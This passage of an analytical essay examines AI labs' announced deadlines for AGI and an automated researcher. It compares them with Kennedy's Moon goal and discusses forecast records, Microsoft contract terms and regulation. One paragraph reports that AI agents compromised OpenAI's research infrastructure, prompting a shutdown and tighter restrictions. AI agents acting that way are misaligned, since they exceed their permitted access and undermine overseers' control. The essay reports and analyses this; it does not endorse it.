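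Altman's end-of-2026 date is the hardest to classify. Some commentators treat it as a promise to investors. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) argues that he must produce AGI before OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, or the company will go to market behind a larger, profitable rival. *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, from the Chinese business site 钛媒体, adds that investors fund whichever company seems closest to AGI, so claiming to be close helps raise funds.

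This is plausible, but Altman gave the date in an interview, and neither article cites a contract or share prospectus that commits OpenAI to it. A date in a prospectus would be a much clearer promise, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

### The goal for September 2026

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". By "intern" it meant AI that does "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days.

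OpenAI published some of the data behind this. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how much the staff used the agents, not the quality of the agents' work. The agents' success rate on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once.

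Human interns also need help, so this does not refute the claim. But OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and judged the result itself, and it gave this definition in the same post that announced success. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, written six months earlier, described a system that could run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. The result looks less complete by that standard, though the description comes from a website and may be stricter than anything OpenAI promised.

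The students in the word game, who also marked their own work, were most tempted to overstate their results after a near miss. A company that has almost reached its goal by the announced month can choose a definition of artificial general intelligence that it already meets, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's announcement was false.

Other dated forecasts have mostly done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by early September and marked four as missed. Besides Musk's, the misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code and Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one success was the forecast of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Five cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and the site picks the loudest predictions,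 which are probably bolder than most. A missed forecast may also have come true after its date.

### Whether the dates changed anything

There is little evidence that an announced date changed what a company or a government did. The best evidence concerns OpenAI's research priorities. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* cites a report by MIT Technology Review that the company had refocused its entire research operation on the automated researcher and moved resources to it. Altman called the two goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). This shows that the goal mattered, but OpenAI might have made the same change without setting a target month.

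The dates' effect on spending is even less clear. Altman presented them alongside a plan for $1.4 trillion of computing, but OpenAI also needs computers to serve its customers. He announced the dates on the day OpenAI finished converting into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can take ordinary investors while stating a public purpose (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). The timing would suit a message to investors, though OpenAI may have just released all its news on one day.

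The evidence on testing suggests that the deadline did not keep OpenAI from delaying work for safety. On 20 July 2026, seven weeks before it declared the intern goal met, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training because AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, while delaying the release of its Astra model for more safety tests, it moved work on the model into more secure research environments.

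The September date did not stop OpenAI from pausing, but the pause may have delayed the goal very little. In the week after the August restrictions, computing for Astra-class training fell by a further 59 percent, while computing for other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. Researchers could also keep using the coding agents they already had. Pausing would be much harder in February 2028, with the automated researcher almost finished and the date a month away.

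There seems to be no clear case of a government changing a law or budget because of one of these dates, or a company cutting a safety test to meet one. By contrast, the effects of Kennedy's deadline are clear from NASA's budget and its managers' notes.

### A landing anyone could check

Kennedy asked for a man to land on the Moon and return safely. A president and Congress had publicly funded the effort, and anyone with a television could see whether NASA had succeeded, so NASA could not have met the deadline by calling a flight around the Moon a landing.

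There is no agreed test for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work. Hassabis says it must be capable of original thought, and has proposed giving an AI only the science known before one of Einstein's discoveries to see if it can make the discovery itself. Press accounts of this test differ. According to 程, the AI would have to reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers, but Kanchwala describes a test on general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

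A published benchmark does not necessarily establish whether artificial general intelligence has been reached either, because the score can depend on how the model is run. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that AI agents must work out for themselves, when it ran with OpenAI's own software and kept a memory of its reasoning. With neutral software it scored 62.7 percent, 钛媒体 reports.

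OpenAI's leaders disagree about whether the company has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). In late August 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was 80 percent of the way, a figure nobody outside the company can check. Altman said it was not quite there, but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. On 3 September its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman's view would put OpenAI nearly four months ahead of Altman's date, which was less than four weeks away in early December.

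According to 钛媒体, OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of revenue once a panel of experts confirmed AGI, which gave Microsoft a strong reason to dispute a claim based on a loose definition. The two companies weakened the link between AGI and these terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 whatever its technology achieves. OpenAI can therefore announce AGI without rewriting its most important contract, and Microsoft has much less reason to object.

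A deadline for AGI is probably safer in its last week if OpenAI can meet it by redefining the term. If the system is not ready on 31 December, Altman can word his claim more carefully without changing the tests. The builders of the American test reactors had similar leeway when they met the anniversary with a low-power test. But a goal as vague as "AGI by December" lacks the main benefit of a deadline, which is helping engineers decide what to leave out. Kennedy's deadline helped NASA settle on one design in 1962, because engineers could ask which design would land people on the Moon in time.

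The March 2028 goal is more like Kennedy's, because research ability is easier to test than general intelligence. In TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman says he would rather define an automated researcher than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". If OpenAI published the test now and let outsiders run it, the company could not easily redefine the goal later. The date would then constrain the work more and also put more pressure on the people doing it.

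Kennedy's goal included the astronaut's safe return, so NASA would have failed if it had landed a crew and lost them. OpenAI says it wants to build its automated researcher "safely" and under human supervision, but it has given no test for either condition. It also admits that it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely, and says it will slow down or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough. An automated researcher with a hidden fault could still pass a test of research ability in March 2028.

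### Preparing governments or feeding a race

Altman said he published the goals because the public ought to know what OpenAI was aiming for. A government can use such a date even if it is probably wrong. Suppose that being unprepared for AGI would cost a country 200 units, and that setting up a team to test AI systems costs 10. The team is worth having if the chance that AGI will arrive on time is more than 5 percent, and the Ledger's success rate of one in five is well above that.

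Hassabis, however, argues that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and that governments should wait until they understand the technology better. If a premature law did 60 units of harm, it would be worth passing only if the chance were above 30 percent. The disagreement is therefore more about the harm of acting too early than about the date. A testing team is cheap and easy to disband, so an uncertain forecast is enough to justify it, while a law that is hard to repeal needs better evidence. Waiting also carries risk. According to Kanchwala, Hassabis himself warned in October of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise their standards.

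The opposing worry is that each announced date makes rivals hurry. Musk already argues that his company must build powerful AI before others do (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*). The effect of dates is hard to isolate because the companies would be competing for customers and investors anyway, and they learn more from each other's products than from interviews.

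A forecast puts little pressure on the person who makes it but may put a lot on other people. If Hassabis forecasts AGI in 2028, a rival company's board may ask why its own plan is for 2030, and his forecast becomes that company's target. An inaccurate forecast can have the same effect. Kennedy nearly set a 1967 deadline for the Moon landing because of a Soviet plan that did not exist. China's targets for 2027 and 2030 could similarly mislead foreign officials who take them for dates by which China expects to have AGI.
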